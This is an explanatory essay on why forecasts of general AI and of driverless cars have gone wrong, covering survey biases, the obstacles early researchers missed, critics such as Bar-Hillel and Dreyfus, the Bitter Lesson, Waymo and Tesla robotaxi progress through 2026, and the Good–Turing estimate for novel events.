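Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed general AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. Investors became excited again in the early 1980s, but mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to one narrow job. A later collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of general AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three were based on when computers would match the estimated computing power of a human brain.

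### Who publishes a date?

As the previous section explained, a field attracts people who think its problems can be solved soon. Among these researchers, the ones who expect general AI soon are also more likely to publish a prediction, because general AI in 15 years is exciting news. Someone who expects it in a century, or has no idea when it will arrive, has little reason to write anything.

Suppose 100 researchers hold the same range of views as the people in Michie's survey, so 27 of them expect general AI within 20 years and 73 do not. If nine of the 27 publish a date and three of the 73 do, a historian will find twelve predictions. Three quarters of those predictions will give 20 years or less, although only about a quarter of the researchers expected general AI that soon.

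AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* estimates the size of this effect by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. The statements come from a collection commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. AI Impacts concludes that surveys give dates very roughly a decade later. Of seven surveys, three gave median dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the comparable statements, three fell within the expected range, and one was two years earlier.

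AI Impacts' edited version of the same collection contains six predictions from before 1980. All six gave a wait shorter than the whole collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so about 1.6% of the time. The early public predictions therefore look unusually optimistic, even compared with later ones. But the dates that six people chose to publish don't show what the rest of the field believed.

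### Is general AI always twenty years away?

People often joke that general AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this with an earlier version of the MIRI collection, which held 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, such as the middle of a range or the median answer from a survey. Michie's survey of 67 computer scientists seems to have counted as one prediction, with no more weight than a journalist's article.

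Armstrong and Sotala divided the 95 predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Among the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, compared with 13 (39%) of the non-expert predictions. Graphs of the two groups looked almost identical, and so did a graph of 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no detectable difference to the predicted dates. One explanation they discuss for the clustering is that twenty years is soon enough to make the work seem relevant, but late enough that nobody can prove the forecaster wrong during their career.

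They also tested the idea that people expect general AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between people's ages and how long they expected to wait for general AI.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already come, so the failed group was bound to consist mostly of predictions that general AI would arrive soon. A 1970 prediction that it would take fifty years, for example, could not have been included. The collection is also a poor test of what people have "always" predicted, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

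Armstrong and Sotala also made an argument that does not depend on the data. Experts become good at judgments when they quickly learn whether each one was right, but someone who predicts general AI usually waits decades to find out. They also distinguished laborious work of a known kind from work that needs a new idea. Managers can often estimate the first kind well, at least when other people are doing it. Nobody is good at predicting when a new idea will come, and with general AI nobody can say which ideas are missing.

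### The misread column

Four years later, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. She had noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Several columns recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and one of these, labelled "expert authority", marked exactly 62 predictions. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had apparently read this column as a list of experts.

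The "expert" label seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on experts' views. Experts who gave an argument or a model went into the other group. Darrach was therefore counted as an "expert", while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups because they had made more than one prediction. Since the groups were mixed in this way, it is not surprising that they gave similar dates.

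Armstrong supplied new figures, using AI Impacts' grouping of the predictors by occupation. In this grouping, AGI researchers are people working specifically on general AI, and AI researchers are everyone else in the field.

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
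| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose 10 to 25 years, and most people outside all three fields expected a longer wait. But the groups are very small. The percentages would fit 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 6 of 22 other AI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists and 1 of 8 others, so if one more person in the last group had chosen 10 to 25 years, its figure would have doubled.

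The table also doesn't show whether AGI researchers knew more or had entered the field because they were optimists. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts gives a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, and neither date has arrived. Even the original graphs compared only people's predictions and could not show whose were more accurate.

This data therefore doesn't support the claim that experts do no better than laypeople. Forecasters still disagree, with dates spread over about a century, and the argument about feedback still stands. Armstrong thought the cluster remained too, because every group except "others" still chose 10 to 25 years more often than other dates. The cluster is looser than before, though, since 36% of all predictions fell within a ten-year range in the original data and the same share covers fifteen years in the new figures.

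People might settle on such dates without any wish to protect their reputations. In a companion review on AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) suggests that someone with no idea when a technology will arrive tends to say 10 to 50 years. Less than ten seems too soon when nobody can see a way to build it, and more than fifty seems overconfident unless the forecaster has a specific obstacle in mind. A forecaster who reasons like this will give a later date each time somebody asks. From a chart of past forecasts, Muehlhauser judged by eye that the median date had become about one year later for every year that passed.

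## What had the early researchers not foreseen?

Some of the obstacles that held up early AI had been described in print before the work began. Claude Shannon had calculated by 1950 how fast a search through chess moves grows, and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel warned in 1953 that good automatic translation was a long way off. Many researchers knew about these problems and expected to get around them quickly. The frame problem, described below, seems to have been new to everyone, and computer vision was far harder than most researchers had guessed. The critics who described the obstacles best mistakenly thought they were permanent.

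### Combinatorial explosion

A program that chooses a chess move by looking ahead has to consider each of its own moves, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) assumed 30 legal moves in a typical position. One move by each side then gives about 30 × 30, or 900, lines of play, and each further pair of moves multiplies the total by 900. Shannon imagined a computer that could examine a million lines a second.

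| Moves ahead by each side | Lines of play | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 2 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| 3 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 656 billion | Nearly 8 days |
| 5 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

This kind of growth is called a combinatorial explosion. Shannon estimated that there are 10<sup>120</sup> possible lines of play in a chess game of typical length, about 40 moves by each side. He calculated that the computer would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Even a computer a thousand times as fast could search only about one more move by each side in the same time.

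Shannon's partial remedy was to look a few moves ahead and then score each position with a rough formula, in which a queen counts as nine pawns and a rook as five. He published both the obstacle and this remedy six years before the Dartmouth conference, which he helped organise. Yet in the same paper he listed machines that translate languages and machines that reason logically as possible developments "in the immediate future".

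The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) made the combinatorial explosion notorious. Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI, and he spent two months reading and consulting researchers. Most of them admitted they were disappointed with what the field had achieved in the previous 25 years. Lighthill singled out one general cause, a "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". In the 1950s, for example, researchers had hoped that computers would prove theorems by applying the rules of logic to a list of axioms, but the number of combinations to try grew so quickly that it cancelled out the benefit of faster computers.

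John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth organisers, answered in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the field had recognised the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning", and that researchers used the word "heuristic" for any device that reduces it. He conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. McCarthy was defending his own field, but Shannon's paper supports his claim that the problem was recognised early. The explosion was therefore a known unknown, because researchers knew about it but overestimated how far a general method could reduce it.

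Mathematicians soon gave them a reason to stop hoping for a complete cure. Suppose a school wants to fit 40 exams into three days so that no pupil has two on the same day. Anyone can check a finished timetable in a few minutes, but there are 3<sup>40</sup> possible timetables, and a computer that tried a million a second would need nearly 400,000 years to try them all. Computer scientists call many problems of this kind NP-complete. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Richard Karp in 1972 showed that a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for all. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

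The theory of NP-completeness covers only methods that always find an exact answer, even in the hardest cases. Schools still manage to timetable their exams, although exam timetabling is hard in this sense. Karp's 1972 paper gave researchers good reason to give up on one perfect method for everything, but they could not have worked out from it how well a program would do on ordinary problems.

### The frame problem

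In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted programs to plan by reasoning in formal logic, which requires stating what each action changes. When they wrote out an example, they found that they also had to state what each action leaves unchanged. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They called this the frame problem.

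Suppose a household robot knows 500 facts about a house and can perform 40 actions. It may need 40 × 500, or 20,000, statements about whether each action changes each fact, and nearly all of them will be like "running a tap doesn't move the sofa." The programmer can't just add a rule that nothing else changes, because carrying a tray also moves the cups on it.

Of the four obstacles, this one is the closest to an unknown unknown. Nobody appears to have described the problem before McCarthy and Hayes, although McCarthy had been proposing programs that reason in logic for about ten years. People don't notice it in daily life, since nobody has to be told that the sofa is still there. Somebody discovered it by trying to write everything down, much as the engineers of a pioneer plant discover an impurity when they start the plant up.

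Logicians later found ways to reduce the number of statements. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed that in many cases a programmer can list, for each fact, the actions that change it, and let the program treat the fact as unchanged otherwise. The robot would then need about 500 longer statements for its facts instead of 20,000 short ones. Philosophers had meanwhile widened the frame problem into the harder question of how a system picks out the few facts that matter from the thousands it has. In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy also saw representing knowledge as a central difficulty, and he thought programs would not get much better at acquiring knowledge for themselves until researchers had made more progress on how to represent it.

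### The knowledge that translation needs

Much of the early research on machine translation followed from a memorandum that the mathematician Warren Weaver sent to about 200 acquaintances in 1949. Weaver argued that anyone who can see enough of the words on either side of an ambiguous word can tell what it means. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gave a counterexample in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers can tell that "pen" means a playpen here because they know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen, a fact that isn't in the surrounding text.

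An English reader immediately takes the pen to be a playpen, though the neighbouring words don't settle the meaning. The reader knows that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen but small enough to fit inside a playpen, and no dictionary or program of the time contained that knowledge. Bar-Hillel wrote that Weaver's argument worked for people because they use their knowledge of the world when they read, and that nearly everyone in the field had wrongly applied it to computers.

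Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that somebody should give the machine the knowledge. He thought this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. Someone who knows there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People work such facts out when they need them. He allowed that a machine might do the same, but nobody had a serious proposal for making it draw the inferences a person would draw in the same circumstances.

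Bar-Hillel also explained why the field seemed closer to success than it was. He estimated that a Russian sentence of twenty words might have a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three possible meanings each. Only about 80 renderings remain, so the program seems to have done more than 99% of the work. But the words it has settled are the easy ones, and Bar-Hillel expected the rest to take many times the effort already spent. He called this an example of the "80% fallacy", a phrase he took from other translation researchers.

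Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that fully automatic translation of high accuracy seemed "out of the question in the near future". He published his views in *American Scientist*, and *Time* then reported them to the general public in *Translation Trouble*. In February 1959 he told the US Office of Naval Research, in his *Report on the State of Machine Translation*, that the aim was unreasonable. The example of the pen came later. He found it "nothing short of amazing" that nobody had made the point about translation before, though he assumed that people had made it many times in other fields. Translation researchers, like the engineers of the Comet, were missing something that others probably knew.

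Researchers soon recognized the problem. Oettinger (1963), another translation researcher, called Bar-Hillel's criticism "too well known to bear repeating" and agreed with its main outlines. He blamed the survival of the old goal on overzealous propagandists and on wishful thinking by the people who wanted translations. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had been funding the work for about a decade when ALPAC, a National Academy of Sciences committee, reviewed it in 1966. ALPAC found that human translators were faster, more accurate and cheaper. Lighthill wrote that enormous sums had been spent on the work "with very little useful result".

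Specialists had heard the warning and many accepted it, but funders took longer to respond. A forecaster in 1960 could have learned to expect trouble with translation just by reading Bar-Hillel.

A forecaster who accepted Bar-Hillel's argument might have been too pessimistic. He claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" meant in his story. Most of his claims covered only the foreseeable future, and he remained right for about half a century. Current language models, trained on enormous quantities of text, usually choose the playpen. They learned the relative sizes of boxes and pens from text that people had written for other reasons, without anyone writing them an encyclopedia. Bar-Hillel had identified the obstacle but did not foresee this way around it, and he had little hope for statistical methods. His longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation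 of Languages* (1960), has a section criticising the "Overestimation of Statistics".

### Computer vision

Papert (1966), *The Summer Vision Project*, proposed using the summer workers at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory to build "a significant part of a visual system". Seymour Papert named eleven people to work on the parts or advise on them, and one of them, the undergraduate Gerald Sussman, coordinated the meetings. The plan was more modest than in the popular story, in which the institute assigned all of computer vision to an undergraduate as a summer job.

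The plan was still very ambitious. By the end of July the program was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August the team would move on to patterned surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The final goal was for the program to name objects by matching them with a list of known ones.

A camera gives a program only a grid of numbers for brightness and colour, and the numbers depend on the light as well as the object. White paper reflects about 80% of the light that falls on it and dark grey card about 10%. If the paper is in shade and gets 100 units of light, while the card is in sunshine and gets 800, both send 80 units to the camera and look the same in the image. Papert's team planned to start by finding connected regions with constant surface properties, but a shadow across a white brick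 breaks one surface into two regions, and a white brick in shade may merge with a grey wall in the sun. People correct for the light without noticing.

Papert had listed shading and highlights among the properties that the program would analyse, so he had foreseen that light would matter but, like de Havilland with metal fatigue, had underestimated the problem. In December 1970, Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a funding request to the Pentagon's research agency, still gave the vision project its own chapter. Two years later, Lighthill reported that programs needed a discouraging amount of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes on a fairly clear background. Even printed letters, which Minsky had offered to bet on in 1961, had been surprisingly difficult, and handwriting seemed "completely out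 of reach".

Some robot builders told Lighthill that they had thought the project precarious or even crazy from the start, and had joined because a long shot attracted them. The difficulty of coordinating hand and eye still surprised them. Researchers had not counted vision among the impossible tasks, as they had perfect chess, because no simple calculation like Shannon's showed how hard it would be.

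### How well did Dreyfus do?

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later compared his claims with what followed and judged much of the paper "astoundingly prescient" (*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, 2014). Dreyfus described a repeating pattern in AI research, in which an early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. A year before the ALPAC report and the Summer Vision Project, he argued that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of ordinary language, that people recognise objects largely by unconscious processes, and that meaning depends on context.

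Armstrong and colleagues also credit Dreyfus with saying that decent chess computers were a long way off. This is generous, because in 1967 he lost to a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, whom Papert had named as an adviser on the vision project. How accurate the prediction was depends on what counts as a decent chess computer.

Dreyfus's larger error was to treat the difficulties he had listed as a limit on what computers could do. He suggested that computers might be close to that limit, that nothing could then be done "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent", and that people should consider non-digital machines. He did not foresee that researchers would find new methods for the problems he had described. Bar-Hillel had made the same mistake five years earlier.

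Armstrong and colleagues think people in 1965 had good reasons not to listen to Dreyfus. He had no training in computing, compared his opponents to alchemists and relied mainly on his own judgment. The Dartmouth organisers looked far more reliable. They had built computers, invented information theory and repeatedly solved hard problems by starting with a simplified model, and they reasonably assumed that the same approach would work for intelligence. They also needed some confidence to think that a computer of the time could hold a mind, since the IBM 701, which one of them had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, enough for about 9,000 letters of text.

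Comparing Bar-Hillel with Dreyfus suggests that it mattered who made the criticism. Bar-Hillel had worked on translation at MIT and gave his colleagues a sentence they could try on their own programs. Within three years, at least one prominent colleague was calling his point well known. Dreyfus was an outsider who ridiculed the field. The historian Daniel Crevier, quoted by Armstrong and colleagues, thought researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's comments much earlier if he had been less aggressive.

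The Dreyfus case doesn't show that outsiders are usually right. A reader of Armstrong's online announcement of the study objected that Dreyfus was included because he had turned out to be partly right, and critics who were simply wrong are easier to forget. Another pointed out that the Dartmouth proposal was also famous and had been very wrong. Both comments are fair, but the first is more damaging to any general rule about outsiders, since five famous cases can't show how often an unknown philosopher predicts better than the experts. Armstrong and colleagues themselves say that outsiders' predictions are usually mistaken, and they conclude that the computer scientists should have been less certain.

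The pattern of successes and disappointments that Dreyfus described was the most useful part of the paper for forecasters, because checking it required no theory of the mind. It was an outside view, with earlier AI projects as the reference class.

### Moravec's paradox

The Dartmouth organisers also had no reason to distrust their sense of which tasks were hard. Computers of the 1950s did arithmetic that only highly skilled people could do, so parsing an English sentence, which any child can do, looked like a modest next step. The roboticist Hans Moravec explained in 1988 why this was misleading. He wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Others named this Moravec's paradox.

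His explanation starts from evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to leave fewer descendants. Natural selection has given people large, efficient brain systems that handle perception and movement without conscious effort. Deliberate reasoning is very recent, so people have little machinery for it and find it tiring. People who judge a task by how much effort it takes are measuring how poorly the human brain suits it. A computer can do long multiplication with almost no work, though people find it hard, but it needs a great deal of computation to pick one toy brick out of a heap, which people find effortless.

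Moravec's evolutionary argument explains why researchers in 1966 could have mistaken vision for a summer's work, but it is less reliable for predicting what machines will do next. For example, it gives conflicting predictions about language, which should be one of the easier things to automate because it is much younger than vision, but should be hard because people speak without effort. Moravec could reply that talking about boxes and pens depends on much older knowledge of boxes and pens. That may be right, but it also allows the theory to fit any outcome.

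The lists of easy and hard tasks for machines have changed as AI has developed. In 1960, translation was a prime example of something that people could do and machines couldn't. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) listed chess, Go and translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that had turned out relatively easy for machines. Its examples of the hardest tasks were making sense of a scene, walking along a crowded pavement and carrying on a conversation, though programs can now converse about almost anything.

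The paradox also depends on which examples are chosen. Sorting red balls from blue ones is easy for people and machines, and forecasting next year's share prices is hard for both. Testing whether tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa, would require a fair sample of all tasks, and it isn't clear what that would mean. It is safer to conclude that how hard a task feels to people is a poor predictor of how hard it will be to automate.

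### Mitchell's four fallacies

In a 2021 paper, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, identified four assumptions that she thought made AI look closer than it was. The second is that what is easy for people must be easy for machines, which Moravec had also challenged.

The first fallacy is that success at a narrow task is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. Bar-Hillel had called this the "first-step fallacy", and Dreyfus took up the term. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which people had described as a first step or a step forward.

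The search methods in Deep Blue did not lead to general AI, but developers extended the methods behind GPT-3 into models that write working programs and solve difficult mathematics problems. A monkey that climbs a taller tree gets no nearer the moon in any useful sense, whereas language models kept gaining new abilities as they grew larger. Nobody can tell yet whether extending these methods will lead to general AI. But a forecaster who compared GPT-3 to the monkey in 2021 would have expected far too little progress over the next five years.

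Mitchell's third fallacy is what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called a wishful mnemonic in 1976. A programmer who names a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" may come to think that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell applied the same warning to the names of tests. By 2021, programs had outscored people on tests with "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their names, but some had done it by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions, and they failed on questions without those quirks. Models have since become much better at reading, but the warning still applies to any new test, because its name describes what the designers hoped to measure.

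The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Drawing on research in psychology and neuroscience, Mitchell argued that human thought depends on the body and the emotions, and she doubted that anyone could separate common sense from them. She cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as one example of the opposite view. He predicted that understanding documents at a human level would probably take networks with trillions of connections. The biggest then had billions, but he thought "the hardware people will fix that".

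Later events have gone mostly against her on this point. Developers have built networks with a trillion connections, and programs with no body answer everyday questions about cups, shadows and hurt feelings that she thought would need the core knowledge of a human infant. This suggests that a machine can do much of the same intellectual work as a person by some other means, which is what matters for a forecast of general AI, though it is not evidence that human understanding works without a body.

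| What looked out of reach | Who thought so | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of "pen" in John's story | Bar-Hillel | Language models usually get it right |
| Reading handwriting | Lighthill | Overcome by networks trained on examples |
| Master-level chess without better ideas than searching more moves | McCarthy | Overcome, largely by searching more moves |
| Carrying on a conversation | Mitchell | Largely overcome |
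| Avoiding odd errors in unfamiliar situations | Mitchell | Better, but not overcome |
| Housekeeping robots | Mitchell | Not overcome |

### The Bitter Lesson

McCarthy's entry in the table shows that people who know a subject well can still misjudge what makes a problem hard. In his reply to Lighthill, he wrote that master-level chess would take more than better ways of searching, because a program would have to recognise the patterns that strong players call ideas. He had also bet £250 that programs would play above the level of an experienced amateur by 1978, and he lost. But recognising those patterns was not the obstacle that mattered. Until the 1970s the best programs examined only the moves that looked promising, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*. Then faster computers and more efficient ways of searching helped programs that searched nearly everything overtake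 them. One of these search methods skips any line that can't affect the choice of move, which in the best case cuts the 656 billion lines in the earlier table to fewer than two million. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, reviewed seventy years of AI research in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that the methods that eventually worked best were general ones that could use growing computing power, above all search and learning. In his account, researchers kept trying to build in what people know about a subject. This usually helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and somebody with a simpler method and a bigger computer overtook them. His first example was chess, followed by Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had wanted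 their own insight to matter more.

His argument fits the four obstacles well. Chess programs play far better than any person, although the game is still too large to search completely. Nobody compiled Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia, and nobody writes out 20,000 statements about taps and sofas for a language model. Modern vision systems learn to recognise a cup from huge numbers of pictures, without a list of rules for regions and boundaries. In each case researchers got past the obstacle without solving the problem as it was first described. A forecaster in 1970 who estimated how long it would take to write the encyclopedia would have been timing a job that nobody was going to do.

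Lighthill had come to the opposite conclusion in 1972. He found that programs succeeded only when they contained a lot of detailed human knowledge about the problem, and he was probably right about the programs he saw. On the computers of the day, built-in knowledge helped more than extra searching. Sutton looked at what happened when computing power grew enormously over several decades. The two findings are compatible, and which one applies to a forecast depends on how far into the future it extends and whether computing keeps getting cheaper.

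Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. The networks that transformed computer vision, for instance, rely on a feature people designed to make them treat a cup the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Language models raise a similar doubt, since nearly all the text they learn from contains knowledge that people had already written down. Sutton's examples are also all successes. His list could not include fields where more computing has not yet worked, so the essay can't show how often the approach fails.

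It also gives no timeline. Someone in 1965 who expected learning and bigger computers to solve translation would have been right about the method but could still have been wrong about the date by fifty years. Good expected a learning machine built from an artificial network of nerve cells, which is closer to what developers build today than Simon's programs were, but his dates were also wrong.

Robot dexterity is the clearest case that still holds in 2026. Lighthill complained that giving a robot the coordination an octopus can learn had proved "repellingly formidable". Factory robots have long repeated fixed movements with great precision, but handling soft, slippery or unfamiliar objects in a strange room is much harder. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, and said that it often made mistakes. Brooks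 argued the same year, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that companies were training robots largely on videos of people at work, which don't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Language models could learn from centuries of writing, but there is no comparable record of what people feel with their fingers.

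## Why did driverless cars take longer than their makers expected?

Driving is another physical skill that most adults manage without much effort, and in the mid-2010s many carmakers and journalists expected computers to master it by about 2020. Passengers can now pay for driverless rides in more than a dozen American cities and in Chinese cities such as Shenzhen. But there are far fewer of these cars than their makers promised, and they operate only in areas the companies have chosen. Most of the delay seems to have been technical, because software that can handle almost every mile still runs into situations it can't handle. Regulation, cost and a strict safety standard also slowed the companies.

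### What the companies promised

| Year | Who | Promise or forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | *The Guardian* | Drivers would become permanent back-seat passengers from 2020 | Nearly all of them still drive |
| 2016 | *Business Insider* | 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 | True only if cars that still need a driver count |
| 2016 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive by then |
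| 2016 | Ford | Cars with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride service in 2021 | Ford stopped funding its driverless partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| 2017 | General Motors | A driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019 | GM postponed it in 2019 and gave up on robotaxis in 2024 |
| 2018 | Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet | Enough cars for a million rides a day by about 2022 | About 70,000 a day in May 2026 |
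| 2019 | Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides came in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the car |

Some of these forecasts look better under a looser definition. *Business Insider*'s forecast included any car that could steer, accelerate and brake with limited help from a driver, and carmakers have sold millions of those. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, so anyone who predicted only that such a service would exist by the end of that year was right. The forecasters were mostly wrong about how many cars there would be and how many places they could drive.

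Musk's 2019 promise failed by any definition. He expected new software to turn cars that customers already owned into robotaxis. Tesla had just begun to fit its cars with a computer called HW3, but it has since told owners that HW3 can't run the unsupervised version of its self-driving software, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027*. New software alone therefore could not have turned those cars into robotaxis.

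Elon Musk has kept setting dates for Tesla's driverless cars. In July 2025 he said robotaxis would reach half the US population by the end of that year. A year later they were in a handful of cities. The Standard's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* describes executives explaining the slow expansion to analysts. Tesla now expects customers' own cars to drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi zones.

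### Where the services stand in late 2026

Waymo, the largest American service, had more than 4,000 cars in 15 cities by September 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. In May it was giving 500,000 rides a week and aiming to reach a million paid rides a week during 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). California's figures for September work out at about 357,000 rides a week there, a record but only 8% above the previous peak in April.

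Waymo's cars still get help from people. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that the company's remote staff assisted cars in California 161,824 times between July and September, or about once every 200 miles and four times per hundred rides.

Tesla's service is much smaller. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that it operates in parts of six metropolitan areas, mainly on slower roads, and had covered nearly two million unsupervised miles by the end of September. In the San Francisco Bay Area every Tesla robotaxi still has a safety driver. Texas had authorised 811 driverless Teslas by October, most of them two-seat Cybercabs, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026).

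The Chinese search company Baidu runs a service called Apollo Go. Baidu (2026) reported a presence in 30 cities, though it is still only testing in some places, such as London and Hong Kong. Its cars drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, while Waymo's drove about 54 million in California alone. Baidu describes its safety record as outstanding but gives no crash rates with these figures.

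Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, and the company estimates that average human drivers would have been in 58 over the same distance. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 180 and 1,020. These comparisons cover city streets but not freeways. Researchers at an institute funded by American car insurers independently checked part of the record and found a similar gap. Over 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, although in Austin their rate for crashes of all kinds was 4% higher than human drivers'.

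### Why roadworks stopped the freeway service

Waymo told Fox Business that its cars pass more than 10,000 construction zones a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). On 11 April 2026, one car had an incident at a freeway closure. Five similar incidents followed in Phoenix on 19 April, and on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo told the federal regulator that its software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, according to Jacobs's *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*.

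If the cars passed 10,000 zones on each of those 38 days, they failed at about one zone in 29,000. Most of the zones were probably on city streets, so the failure rate on freeways must have been higher. Even so, a freeway test drive of a few hundred miles would probably have shown nothing wrong.

Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software and began returning them at the end of July. On 5 November, three cars drove into another closed section of freeway, on US Route 101. The next day, one tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides in all its other markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

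CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other problems from the past year. Cars passed stopped school buses, entered flooded streets, shut down during a power cut and disrupted traffic around a fireworks display. Earlier recalls involved poles and a towed vehicle whose movements the software might predict wrongly.

These are ordinary events. Waymo's engineers had certainly thought of roadworks and school buses, so as general categories these were known unknowns. But the engineers apparently had not prepared the software for particular versions, such as a closed ramp where the car is also trying to avoid another hazard. A list of categories can look complete while missing most of the versions within each one.

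### How often does something new turn up?

An engineer can estimate how often unfamiliar events will happen without knowing what any of them will be. The method is called the Good–Turing estimate. I. J. Good, who later predicted an ultraintelligent machine, published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It needs only a log of past events, sorted into kinds:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of events

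Suppose a company has logged 10,000 odd situations on the road, and 1,200 of them are of kinds that appear only once in the log. The chance that the next odd situation will be of a new kind is about 1,200 ÷ 10,000, or 12%.

This works if the entries in the log arrived in random order, because each was then equally likely to be last. The last entry would have been new to the company if no other entry is of the same kind, which is true of 1,200 of the 10,000 entries. It therefore had a 12% chance of being new, and the next entry has almost the same chance.

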